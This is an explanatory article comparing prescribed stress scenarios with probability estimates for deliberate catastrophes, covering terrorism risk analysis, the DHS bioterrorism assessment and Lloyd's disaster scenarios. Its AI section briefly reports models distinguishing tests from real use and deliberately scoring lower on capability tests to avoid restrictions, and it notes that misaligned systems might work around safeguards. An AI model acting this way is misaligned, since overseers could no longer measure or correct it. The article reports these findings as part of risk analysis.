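# Prescribed Stress Scenarios and Probability Estimates for Deliberate Catastrophes, Including AI Misuse and Loss of Control

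## What stress scenarios and probability estimates each tell you

Insurers, financial supervisors and emergency planners use two kinds of analysis to prepare for rare disasters. In a prescribed scenario, an organisation must assume that a specified severe event has happened and assess whether it would cope. A probabilistic estimate gives the likelihood of events or losses of given sizes over a period, usually a year. Many of the hazards studied in these ways, such as storms and earthquakes, do not respond to anyone's preparations. Deliberate catastrophes are different because a person, or possibly an AI system, causes them by acting against the people trying to prevent them.

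PreventionWeb's *Deterministic and probabilistic risk*, an explainer from the United Nations disaster-risk office, compares the scenario method to a stress test, such as checking whether a hospital could cope with a major earthquake. Analysts call such a scenario deterministic because they fix the event and then calculate its effects without considering chance. Inspectors in the Dominican Republic assessed 85 schools this way and identified where strengthening would help, which they could do without knowing the odds of an earthquake in any given year. Probabilistic analysis considers thousands of plausible events and estimates how often losses of each size will occur. Some scenarios are compulsory, such as Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios* in the London insurance market, which stress-test individual underwriting syndicates and the market as a whole.

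### One portfolio, two questions

Suppose an insurer covers property that three kinds of attack could damage. The figures are invented, and for simplicity each kind happens at most once a year and independently of the others. A small attack has a 5% chance of happening in any year and would cost the insurer £50m. A medium one has a 1% chance and would cost £300m, and a large one has a 0.4% chance and would cost £1bn.

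The expected annual loss is £9.5m, which is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability (£2.5m, £3m and £4m). The insurer needs at least this much in premiums each year, before expenses, to break even over the long run. The figure describes actual years poorly, because about 94% of them have no losses and the rest have losses of at least £50m.

Catastrophe modellers measure the risk of bad years with the exceedance probability, the chance that loss in a year is larger than a stated amount. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), a paper from the Casualty Actuarial Society, shows the usual calculation. The modeller ranks the events from the most costly down, multiplies together the chances that each one does not happen, and subtracts the product from one. For a loss of £300m or more, the chance that neither the medium nor the large attack happens is 0.99 × 0.996, or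 about 98.6%, so the exceedance probability is about 1.4%. The return period is one divided by this probability, here about 71 years.

| Attack | Annual probability | Loss | Share of expected annual loss | Chance of a loss this large or larger | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.4% | £1bn | £4m | 0.4% | 250 years |
| Medium | 1% | £300m | £3m | about 1.4% | about 71 years |
| Small | 5% | £50m | £2.5m | about 6.3% | about 16 years |

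A return period describes the chance of a loss in any one year, though it is easy to misread as a timetable. The insurer has about a 13% chance of suffering at least one loss of £300m or more in the next ten years. Because each year is "a new roll of the dice", as PreventionWeb puts it, a loss of that size last year would not change the figure.

A prescribed scenario tests only whether the insurer, with the same portfolio, would survive the £1bn attack if it happened, so the test doesn't use the 0.4% probability. Suppose the insurer holds £1.2bn of capital, and its supervisor has set a pass mark requiring it to have £400m left after the attack. The attack would leave £200m, so the insurer fails by £200m. It can respond by raising capital, buying reinsurance or covering less property.

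A small change in a small probability can greatly change how much capital an insurer must hold. Suppose a different rule requires the insurer to hold enough capital for its 1-in-200-year loss, the amount that a year's losses have only a 0.5% chance of exceeding. For this portfolio that amount is £300m, and an insurer that held no more than that would be insolvent after the large attack. If the experts raise their estimate of the chance of the large attack from 0.4% to 0.6%, the 1-in-200-year loss jumps from £300m to £1bn, while the result of the prescribed scenario does not change.

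The scenario shows that the insurer is £200m short, but not whether closing the gap is worth the money. (One way to approach that question is to work out the break-even probability, which is how likely the attack would have to be for the spending to pay.) Somebody also had to choose £1bn rather than £100m or £10bn, and that choice usually rests on a view of what is likely. *Terrorism Threats and the Insurance Market* (2006), congressional testimony from the catastrophe-modelling firm Risk Management Solutions, describes a real case. American insurers would typically pick a truck bomb of two or five tons as their benchmark, and might then rule that such a bomb anywhere in the country must not cost them more than, for instance, $100m. They picked the truck bomb partly because this kind of attack was "relatively likely to occur", so the rule depended on a judgement of likelihood even though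 it included no percentage.

Conditional probability, the chance of an outcome given that some earlier event has occurred, connects the two methods. The 0.4% in the example might come from a 2% chance that somebody attempts the large attack and a 20% chance that an attempt succeeds. A prescribed scenario assumes the attack and examines only what follows, which is often the part that people can investigate directly. A security team can try to break into a building many times and count its successes, but nobody can rerun a terrorist group's decision to attack.

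### Why an attacker weakens the frequency record

Hurricane modellers have a long record to work from, and the Casualty Actuarial Society paper builds its exceedance curves from United States cyclones going back to 1851. A storm's path also does not depend on where people have built sea walls. But *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) points out that terrorists and hostile states can observe a defender's vulnerabilities and adapt their plans to them.

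*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how probability estimates can become unreliable when attackers respond to them. In one example, a defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they may be too unlikely to succeed, so he carries out the third. The attacks that the experts thought most likely then have a probability of zero. Another attacker, unsure of his own judgement, attempts whichever attack the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed. His choice makes the analysis come true, but it would have done the same for a random ranking.

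Secrecy solves this problem but leaves another. Brown and Cox imagine two port cities. An attack on port A has a 30% chance of succeeding and an attack on port B a 60% chance, and a successful attack on an unprotected port would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port strongly, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths to 200,000 at whichever port is hit. Suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work. There is a 40% chance that he learns it would fail and turns to A. A defender who looks only at the success probabilities would expect an attack on B and protect only that port, which would save 540,000 lives on average. Splitting the protection would save 576,000.

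The margin is modest and the numbers are stylised. More importantly, the probability of an attack on A is zero, 30% or 40% depending on what the attacker can research, and the defender may have no way of knowing which figure applies. In the 30% case, the attacker can investigate both ports, and there is a 28% chance that he finds neither attack workable and does nothing.

Ezell and colleagues defended the formula then in use for terrorism risk, which multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences. They argued that all probabilities are conditional on what the analyst currently knows, so terrorism is not fundamentally different from an earthquake. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that defenders cannot produce valid estimates of actions that depend on knowledge the defenders lack.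 Both positions have merit. A defender can always state a degree of belief, and Brown and Cox accept that an analyst can try to model what the attacker might learn. In their example, the simple prediction is correct when the attacker's research could barely change the odds. But the defender can no longer be sure that a well-trained and well-calibrated expert will be close to the truth.

Records of attacks also contain few of the events that matter most. Suppose the insurer looks back over fifty years and finds no attack on the £1bn scale. The chance of finding none is 82% if the true annual probability is 0.4%, 74% if it is 0.6%, and still 36% if it is 2%. The record therefore cannot distinguish a probability of 0.4% from one of 0.6%, although the insurer's capital requirement more than tripled between the two. GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2002), testimony from the audit office of the US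 Congress, reported that after the attacks of September 2001 insurers believed nobody could estimate the frequency or size of future terrorist losses, and that they were withdrawing from the market.

A quiet period is also less reassuring for deliberate attacks than for floods. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until his chance of success passes some threshold. A more patient attacker waits longer, and his eventual attack is more likely to succeed.

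Attackers can also combine events that the arithmetic treats as independent. If the attacks are independent, the portfolio above has a 1-in-25,000 chance of suffering both the medium and the large attack in the same year. If the group capable of the large attack always mounts the medium one alongside it, the chance of losing at least £1.3bn in a year rises to 1 in 250, but the expected annual loss is still £9.5m.

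Publishing a prescribed scenario can also change what attackers do. If an insurer discloses that it has prepared for a two-ton bomb, an attacker has a reason to consider something else. The test result remains valid, since it concerns only what a two-ton bomb would do, but it may have little relevance to the attack that eventually comes.

### AI misuse and loss of control

AI misuse is harm caused by people who use an AI system as a tool, for example in a cyberattack. It has all the features just described, because the attacker is still a person choosing a target. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, so small events are not scarce, but there is little data on serious harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett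 and colleagues (2025) describe a "paucity of data" on harm traceable to AI and use expert judgement to fill the gap. They make an exception for biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. That limit is based on years before the newest systems were available, so it may not hold now that people can use them.

A model can separate the chance of a catastrophe from the loss that would follow, as *Dark Speculation* (2025) does for advanced AI. Someone must still specify how large that loss would be, and for an unprecedented attack this can be as hard as estimating its frequency.

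Loss of control is harm caused by an AI system acting outside what its developers or users authorised, when they cannot promptly stop it. Bengio and colleagues instead require the system to be outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not require the loss to be permanent. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possibilities by severity and how hard they are to stop. They range from "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily, to human extinction. "Bounded" loss of control falls between the two: it does great damage and is hard to contain. A severe scenario that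 an organisation hopes to survive belongs in this middle range.

In some of these cases the AI system resembles an adversary. A misaligned system (one that tends to act in ways that conflict with its developers' or users' intentions) might detect a safeguard and work around it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on a capability test after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. This is similar to Brown and Cox's example of an attacker who reads the ranking, because in both cases the measurement changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

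Other cases have no adversary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes cases ranging from accidental to intentional, including people passively ceding control. Stix and colleagues allow for "pure malfunctions", which are failures without misalignment. Ordinary engineering failure statistics are a better guide to these than the study of terrorism. The categories can also overlap, since a person could instruct a system to escape human control.

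An AI developer also has one advantage over a government facing a terrorist group. The developer decides what the system can access and what it is permitted to do, and can test the same system thousands of times. The value of these tests depends on whether the system behaves the same way outside them.

Experts still disagree on the odds. Bengio and colleagues found that some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. There is no long record of comparable events to settle the matter, and developers and governments have to act before there is one. They therefore need to know what they can test and decide while the probability is in dispute.

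## Putting probabilities on deliberate attacks

The formula that Ezell and colleagues defended is usually written as risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attempt in a given period, and vulnerability is the probability that an attempt succeeds. In these terms, the large attack on the insurer's portfolio has a threat of 2%, a vulnerability of 20% and a consequence of £1bn, so its risk is £4m a year.

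Governments have mostly used the formula to rank targets and decide which to protect. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, traced several methods for prioritizing American infrastructure protection to the formula, including one that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used.

### Estimating the three factors

McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, proposed assessing risk in a fixed order. Analysts list the plausible attacks on a site, then assess the consequences, the vulnerability and the threat, meaning the likelihood of an attack. Threat is the hardest of these three factors to investigate. Finally, analysts compare the benefits and costs of protection.

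The consequences of an attack are harder to estimate when sites depend on one another. Brown and Cox point out that losing an electricity substation matters mainly if the failure spreads into a blackout like the one in the north-eastern United States in 2003. An analyst who scores each substation separately cannot tell which losses would spread.

To estimate threat, analysts usually rely on expert elicitation, in which they define an event precisely, ask specialists how likely it is and combine the answers. One way to get a number is to ask about bets. An expert who would pay up to £20 for a ticket worth £1,000 if the attack happens this year is treating it as 2% likely. But rare attacks happen too seldom to show which experts' estimates are accurate.

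An event tree divides the problem into smaller questions. Each branching point is a step in the attack, such as choosing a target or avoiding detection, and experts estimate the probability of each branch assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole sequence, so small errors at each step can add up to a large error in the result. If a plot must get through ten steps and experts give each an 80% chance, the plot's estimated chance of success is about 11%. At 70% a step, it is about 3%.

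### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

A 2004 presidential directive called for an assessment of biological threats every two years. DHS produced one in 2006, covering 28 biological agents, to guide spending on biodefence. Its analysts built an event tree in which the first stage was how often a group would start an attack and the sixteenth was whether there would be further attacks. Intelligence analysts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' choices, and computer models estimated the casualties. DHS then reported each agent's risk as a share of the total, not as expected deaths.

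The National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, reviewed the method at the department's request. In 2008 its committee recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. It objected mainly that the tree treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like the failure of a valve in a reactor. The experts' fixed probabilities couldn't reflect how terrorists adjust to the government's defences. The committee wanted the probability of each choice to be "an output of analysis, not an input".

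The committee also found the assessment needlessly complicated. DHS had asked experts for a distribution over each probability instead of a single figure. An expert might say that a step had between a 10% and a 30% chance, centred on 20%. The committee showed that using only the average of each distribution would have given the same results. It also wanted to drop the stage for repeated attacks, because one attack would change every assumption in the model.

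Reporting only shares of the total was a separate problem, because shares are enough to rank agents but not to set a budget. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk is worth £10m a year if the total is £100m a year, but only £1m if the total is £10m.

DHS (2008) responded at length to a draft of the review. It said that only one of the alleged mathematical errors was real and that that error had not affected the results. It also said that White House officials had wanted relative rankings and that restoring the absolute figures would take "a push of a button". According to the department, a simpler analysis it ran in parallel confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. That suggests the ranking did not depend much on the event tree, although both analyses could have relied on the same mistaken assumptions about the attackers.

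DHS answered the main objection by saying that the intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities, so the numbers already reflected an intelligent adversary. The department said one committee member had accepted that analysts could do this. But even a well-informed probability describes the attacker's choice under the defences the analyst had in mind, and officials comparing new defences need to know how that choice would change.

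### How the formula can misrank targets

Cox extended the criticism beyond bioterrorism in his 2008 paper and his later work with Brown. One argument in these works, which Brown and Cox repeat in their exchange with Ezell, is that the formula ignores correlations between the factors, and that these correlations can reverse a ranking.

Suppose two sites each face a 1% chance of attack a year, with the same loss at stake. The first has no guards on half of all days. Attacks succeed 80% of the time on those days and always fail on the others, so the site's average vulnerability is 40%. The second site's vulnerability is 60% every day, so by the formula it is at greater risk. But an attacker who has watched the first site will come when the guards are away and have an 80% chance of success. The formula would work if vulnerability meant the chance of success on the days when attackers actually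 come, but a security team that tests the first site on random days would measure the 40% average instead.

Acting on a ranking can also make it wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a group will attack either a terminal or a depot this year. Experts think there is a 70% chance it would choose the terminal and a 30% chance it would choose the depot. An attack on the terminal has a 50% chance of succeeding and would cost £400m if it did. An attack on the depot has a 40% chance of succeeding and would cost £600m if it did. The expected loss is £14m a year at the terminal and £7.2m at the depot, so the terminal ranks first.

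The defender can afford to cut an attack's chance of success to 10% at either the terminal or the depot, but not both. For the same money, the defender could protect both lightly and cut the chance to 30% at the terminal and 25% at the depot. The figures below are expected losses per year.

| Measure | If the 70/30 split never changes | If the group would choose the terminal | If the group would choose the depot |
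|---|---|---|---|
| No new protection | £21.2m | £20m | £24m |
| Protect the terminal | £10m | £4m | £24m |
| Protect the depot | £15.8m | £20m | £6m |
| Protect both lightly | £12.9m | £12m | £15m |

If the experts' split stays fixed, protecting the terminal looks best because it more than halves the expected loss. But a group looking for the easier target would now go to the depot, and the expected loss would be £24m, more than the £21.2m the defender started with. Protecting both sites lightly limits the loss to £15m wherever the group goes.

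A long record of attacks might not warn the defender that this could happen. Brown and Cox give an invented record of more than 2,000 attacks of two types. The defender sees only the bottom row of this table, while the attackers know which of them are elite and which are ordinary.

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
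| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed more often with type B. To the defender, type A looks about four times as likely to succeed, but only because elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. If the defender strengthens defences against type A and the attackers switch to type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

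The example shows that the formula can mislead even when the data are plentiful and accurate, but not how often this would happen. Elite attackers presumably had some reason, such as cost, for mostly choosing type A, and the same reason might stop them from switching. The 91% also comes from only 11 attacks, so even a real defender who could see the whole table would be unsure about it.

### Modelling the attacker's response

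An analyst can instead try to infer the attacker's choice from what the attacker wants and can see. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox recommending models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. The report by the council's committee, the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, describes three similar methods in one chapter.

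The smallest change would keep most of the event tree. Wherever a terrorist makes a decision, the analyst would assume the terrorist chooses the option with the highest expected damage, instead of using the experts' probabilities. Chance events, such as whether a device works, would keep their probabilities. Another approach uses game theory and treats the consequences as variable.

The third approach is an optimisation in three steps. The defender buys defences *d*, the attacker sees them and picks an attack *a*, and the defender then limits the damage with the mitigation *m* that the earlier spending made possible. If *D* is the expected damage and *M* is the amount that mitigation removes, the defender solves:

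min over *d* of { max over *a* of [ *D*(*d*, *a*) − max over *m* of *M*(*d*, *a*, *m*) ] }

The defender finds the worst attack against each affordable set of defences and buys the set whose worst attack does the least damage. With the terminal and the depot, where there is no mitigation, the defender therefore protects both lightly.

DHS objected that this amounts to planning for the worst case. It said a terrorist would have to know which early choices lead to the greatest harm, which even the US government could not always predict after years of modelling. A realistic model would need data on the consequences that terrorists expect, which DHS did not have.

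The committee's partial answer was that an attacker pursuing some other goal will do no more damage than the model predicts. But the defender may still have bought the wrong protection. If the group is set on attacking the terminal because of what it symbolises, protecting both sites lightly leaves an expected loss of £12m a year, compared with £4m if only the terminal were protected.

The defender can also allow for an attacker who makes mistakes. In *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* (2019), a security agency assumes that its adversary's probabilities resemble its own. Because it cannot know them exactly, it draws them at random from a range. Each draw may lead the adversary to a different decision, and the agency estimates the threat from the share of draws that lead to an attack.

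Suppose the group chooses whichever site it believes is easier, and its estimate for each site could be wrong by up to 20 percentage points in either direction. If all errors are equally likely and independent, it chooses the unprotected terminal about 72% of the time, close to what the experts said. Once the defender protects the terminal, the group chooses it only about 4% of the time, assuming its estimate there lies anywhere from zero to 30%. With this defence, the expected loss is about £23m a year, compared with about £13m if the defender protects both sites lightly. The probability of each choice changes with the defences, as the committee wanted. The 20-point range is still a judgement, but the defender can easily try other values.

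People can also play the attacker, which is called red teaming. The committee recommended it as an inexpensive way to find what planners have overlooked, though it does not show how to divide a budget between defences. The committee conceded that each of its three models might be inadequate alone, and that nobody yet knew how long the game-theory version would take to run on a problem of realistic size. The terrorism models that firms such as Risk Management Solutions sell to insurers also depend on judgements about what attackers will choose.

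### The case for keeping the probabilities

The two sides knew each other's work well. Parnell chaired the council's committee and Brown was a member. Steve Bennett, who managed the DHS assessment, co-wrote the 2010 defence of probabilistic analysis with Ezell and others.

Ezell and colleagues argued that expected loss is a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, and that probability is a disciplined way for analysts to state their uncertainty. An official dividing a budget will act on some view of what is likely, and a written probability at least lets others challenge that view. Ezell later added that toy examples do not prove the alternatives would work on real problems.

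Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. That is correct, but a counterexample does not show how often the formula would mislead DHS, or whether a more elaborate model would do better. None of these arguments rests on a comparison of either method's predictions with later attacks.

For evidence about forecasting in general, Brown and Cox cited Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts. They read it as showing that expert probabilities for the actions of states, combatants and leaders were slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a US military research project that aimed to predict crises with 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox responded by quoting an evaluation of that project, which found that a crude model could come close to the target mostly by assuming that existing conflicts would continue. Such a model misses every new conflict.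 Accuracy is a poor test of forecasts of rare attacks for the same reason, since someone who predicts each year that the insurer's £1bn attack will not happen will be right 99.6% of the time without ever giving a warning.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), by a different committee, took a middle position. It advised DHS to treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, while recognising how complex each is for terrorism. Calling risk a function keeps the three factors without requiring anyone to multiply them. Security Today's *Report Reviews DHS Approach To Risk Analysis* (2010) reported that the reviewers found the framework generally appropriate but often badly applied by the department, though they considered the department's work on natural disasters mature.

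### Estimates that defenders can still use

Estimates of vulnerability and consequence remain useful if analysts state the conditions. "A 40% chance of success" means little unless they specify who is attacking, what the attackers know and which defences are in place. With those details, a team can test the figure and revise it when the defences change. This is why Brown and Cox's elite and ordinary attackers need separate estimates.

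A range represents uncertainty about the attacker's choice better than a single number does. It can show whether that uncertainty affects the decision, although, as the council's committee correctly noted, it does not change the average result. In the example, protecting the terminal is better than protecting both sites lightly if the chance that the group switches to the depot after the defender protects the terminal is below 40%, and worse if it is above 55%. In between, the answer depends on which site the group would attack if both had light protection. Two experts who put the chance at 60% and 90% should still recommend the same measure, because both estimates are above 55%.

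Defenders therefore learn more from comparing protective measures than from ranking targets. Brown and Cox note that better information has no value if it could not change the decision, so an agency need not narrow a range that already lies entirely above or below the decision threshold. They recommend putting less effort into guessing where terrorists will strike and more into calculating which investments would best keep infrastructure working after an attack. Those calculations still require someone to specify the attacks that the infrastructure must withstand.

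## Lloyd's Realistic Disaster Scenarios

Lloyd's of London is an insurance market where many separate businesses, called syndicates, sell cover under one name. A managing agent runs each syndicate, and investors, called members, provide its capital. In 2023, 51 managing agents ran 78 syndicates that wrote a total of £52.1bn in premiums, according to doc.surf's *Lloyd's of London*.

Syndicates often share large risks, so one event can hit dozens of them at once. If twenty syndicates each insure $50m of property on the same street, each manager sees an exposure of $50m while the market has $1bn at stake. Members also have an interest in one another's solvency, because Lloyd's can draw on a mutual Central Fund if a syndicate and its members cannot pay a claim. The fund was part of a £2.9bn pool at the end of 2024. Lloyd's therefore needs to find losses that build up across the market and no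 single syndicate can see. For events that could affect most of the market, it adds up the losses that all the syndicates report.

### From oil platforms to a full set of scenarios

Verisk's *Why Lloyd's Underwriters Need to Consider Casualty Disaster Scenarios* traces the scenarios to three disasters: the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California. Piper Alpha alone cost insurers $1.4bn. Lloyd's says in its timeline, *New frontiers and greater risk*, that it introduced the framework in 1995 to make syndicates show that they knew accurately how much they could lose at major offshore complexes. The timeline also lists the scenarios under 2003, two years after the September 11 attacks caused what was then the market's largest single loss. Verisk also dates the start to the mid-1990s, so the later entry probably refers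 to an expanded version.

Syndicates have long used shared software for parts of the exercise. Insurance Journal (2004) reported that Risk Management Solutions had issued instructions for running that year's scenarios in its catastrophe model. Managing agents with 80% of the market's capacity licensed the model. Shared software makes results easier to compare and add up, but an error in it could skew most of the market's results in the same direction.

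Lloyd's groups the compulsory scenarios for 2026 under eleven headings. Nine cover natural disasters, such as a Florida windstorm, a Japanese earthquake and a flood in the United Kingdom. The other two cover terrorism, with two scenarios, and cyber risks, with four. Syndicates report a group of more specialised scenarios, such as the loss of a satellite or a major industrial complex, only if the loss would exceed a threshold. For a collision between two airliners, Lloyd's *2026 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2025) sets the threshold at a loss before reinsurance of 10%, or after reinsurance of 3%, of the syndicate's economic capital (the amount Lloyd's requires it to hold) plus expected profit.

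Each syndicate also devises two scenarios of its own, which must be realistic events that represent its largest accumulations of risk outside the other scenarios. From the 2027 planning round, syndicates must also describe these events to Lloyd's on a separate form and say whether each is a natural catastrophe.

The airliner collision can happen over any major city, and each syndicate must assume that it involves the two airlines to which it has the largest exposures. Every syndicate therefore reports a severe loss, but Lloyd's cannot add the results together because different syndicates will have chosen different airlines. Lloyd's can add up the losses from a compulsory scenario, because it describes the same event for everyone, but that event may miss the place where a particular syndicate is most exposed.

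### A two-tonne bomb in Manhattan

In the Manhattan terrorism scenario, attackers set off a two-tonne bomb at a specified location. Lloyd's prescribes the share of insured property value destroyed at each distance from the blast. The insured values below are invented.

| Distance from the bomb | Insured value | Prescribed damage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 metres | $200m | 100% | $200m |
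| 200 to 400 metres | $400m | 25% | $100m |
| 400 to 500 metres | $300m | 10% | $30m |
| Total | $900m | | $330m |

The syndicate needs only a map of its policies and some multiplication. It doesn't have to model how a blast wave travels between tall buildings, and two syndicates with the same policies should report the same property loss. The simplification that makes the results consistent also makes them less accurate, since real damage would not stop at the edge of a circle.

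Lloyd's sets separate percentages for fire damage. These matter because some American states require insurers to pay for a fire that follows a terrorist attack even if the policy excludes terrorism. Suppose $50m of the property nearest the bomb is in these states and insured under policies that exclude terrorism. The syndicate would owe nothing for the blast damage to those buildings, which would reduce its loss to $280m before adding the prescribed fire damage.

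The specification also fixes the numbers of deaths and injuries, so syndicates that sell life, accident or workers' compensation cover all start from the same figures. It excludes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear effects. A bomb that also scattered radioactive material could make the area unusable long after the blast, and the $330m does not include that cost.

Lloyd's controls those risks differently. According to its *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026), syndicates generally need express permission before they insure against war or nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological attack. They must also forecast how much of this cover they will sell in each listed country and region. The forecast shows how much they could lose in a region without anyone having to specify an attack.

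### How the results limit what syndicates can insure

The 2027 guidance caps the losses that syndicates may report under the scenarios. The loss before reinsurance must not exceed 80% of economic capital plus forecast profit, and the final net loss, after reinsurance, must not exceed 30%. These limits also apply to the two scenarios that each syndicate devises itself, unless the syndicate calculates its capital with its own internal model instead of Lloyd's standard model.

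Suppose the syndicate in the Manhattan example has economic capital of $450m and a forecast profit of $50m. Its loss limits are $400m before reinsurance and $150m after. The $330m loss is within the first limit, but if reinsurers would pay $150m of the claims, the remaining $180m would exceed the second limit by $30m.

The syndicate could buy another $30m of reinsurance or insure less property. To cut the loss by $30m, it could give up $30m of cover within 200 metres of the bomb, $120m in the middle zone or all $300m in the outer zone. A dollar of cover near the prescribed bomb therefore uses up ten times as much of the limit as a dollar of cover 450 metres away.

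Because forecast profit counts towards the limits, a more optimistic business plan permits larger losses. Raising the profit forecast by $20m would increase the net limit by $6m without adding any capital.

Under the 30% net limit, a syndicate could also suffer three events at the limit in a year and still have a tenth of its capital and forecast profit left, provided it had earned that profit and its reinsurers had paid in full each time.

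Syndicates forecast losses for the coming year in their business plans, and twice a year they report losses on the policies in force. Lloyd's *2026 Market Returns to Exposure Management and Outwards Reinsurance* requires a syndicate that expects to breach a limit to tell Lloyd's in advance. Lloyd's wants the forecasts to be realistic estimates of the largest losses a syndicate anticipates. In the past, some syndicates may have reported the most they were willing to lose, which could be far more than their planned business would ever expose them to.

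In the business plan, syndicates forecast the total annual loss from storms and earthquakes that they have a 1-in-30 chance of exceeding, both worldwide and for American windstorms and North American earthquakes. For terrorism and cyber, they forecast the losses from specific scenarios. This difference fits the available evidence, since a loss expected about once in thirty years is common enough for a long weather record to contain several examples.

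### Cyber scenarios without a map

The four cyber scenarios cover a theft of data from large organisations, an attack that causes a blackout, a failure at a cloud-computing provider and the spread of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Any of these could affect policyholders on several continents at once, so a syndicate can't find its accumulations of risk by location. It has to know which policyholders depend on the same software, cloud service or power supply, and the policyholders may not know this themselves.

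For natural disasters, Lloyd's estimates the loss to the whole insurance industry, which syndicates can use to check their own results. If a hurricane would cost the industry $100bn and a syndicate normally has 0.2% of the market in that region, it should expect to lose roughly $200m. A result of $20m would suggest either an unusual portfolio or a mistake. Lloyd's gives no such estimate for the terrorism and cyber scenarios. The damage percentages partly make up for this in Manhattan, but the cyber losses depend more on each syndicate's assumptions about how far an attack would spread and how long systems would be down.

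Late in 2025, Lloyd's began developing four replacement cyber scenarios with outside modelling firms and the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents the managing agents. It did so because the threat had changed and some in the market doubted the "appropriateness and relevance" of the existing set. During 2026, syndicates have had to calculate their losses under both the current and the draft scenarios. Because both calculations use the same policies, comparing them can show how much a reported loss depends on the choice of scenario.

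Lloyd's is also revising its credit and political scenarios. A panel at a January 2026 meeting discussed plans for compulsory scenarios in this area and work on one involving a limited war in the South China Sea (LMA, 2026). One difficulty was getting syndicates to classify industries consistently so that their results can be added up.

### The live exercise of May 2026

In 2026, syndicates had twelve weeks to report their scenario losses on policies in force on 1 January. After a real attack, an insurer would need a first estimate within days.

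The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, tested this in its Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test (DyGIST). The Bank of England's *Update on 2026 DyGIST* said the PRA intended to invite firms that together account for more than 80% of premiums in the market it regulates. Alfon (2026), in *DyGIST 2026*, described a planned live simulation, mainly over three weeks in May, with new information each week.

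The shocks included a fall in global markets, a cyber event that disrupted manufacturing, an earthquake and tsunami in the Pacific Northwest, an Atlantic hurricane and a windstorm in the United Kingdom, according to the LMA's *Risk, Sustainability and Climate Risk Update, Q2 2026* (2026). The PRA also stress-tested reinsurance recoveries, which are a weak point in any net loss limit because reinsurers may not pay in full. If the Manhattan syndicate bought the extra cover and its reinsurers then paid only half of the $180m they owed, its net loss would rise from $150m to $240m.

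Firms had to estimate their losses early, explain their assumptions to the PRA and revise the figures as more information arrived. They also had to decide how to respond and show that their plans were realistic. The PRA told them not to hold formal board meetings, so some used stand-in boards and daily briefings. Afterwards, firms completed a questionnaire about how they had made decisions. Lloyd's asked syndicates for further data to estimate the effect on the whole market's solvency.

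Nafisah Hussain of the International Underwriting Association, a trade body, said that neither the firms nor the PRA team taking part knew the scenarios beforehand (quoted in Cueto, 2026, *London insurers face live PRA stress test*). Hussain called the combination of events unlikely but "still within the bounds of possibility". Surprise makes an exercise a better test of crisis management. It also stops firms from arranging their portfolios around the scenario, which they can do when Lloyd's publishes the details in advance.

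In late July 2026, the Bank of England was still analysing the submissions and planned to publish sector-wide findings later in the year. KPMG's *PRA Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test* (2026) gave an early account. The exercise strained the teams that track exposures and reinsurance, which had to work out under pressure what contracts covered. Firms that had rehearsed appeared to cope better. KPMG sells help with such rehearsals, so its account is weaker evidence than the Bank's findings will be. KPMG also noted that firms lacked the market data they would have in a real crisis, and that the exercise did not test how they would respond to their customers' behaviour.

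### Attacks outside the scenarios

A circle with a radius of 500 metres covers about 1.3% of Manhattan. If attackers set off the same bomb 300 metres from the prescribed location, in the middle of the syndicate's $400m cluster of property, the $200m cluster might then be in the middle zone and the $300m cluster still in the outer one. The loss would be $480m instead of $330m, exceeding the syndicate's gross limit of $400m.

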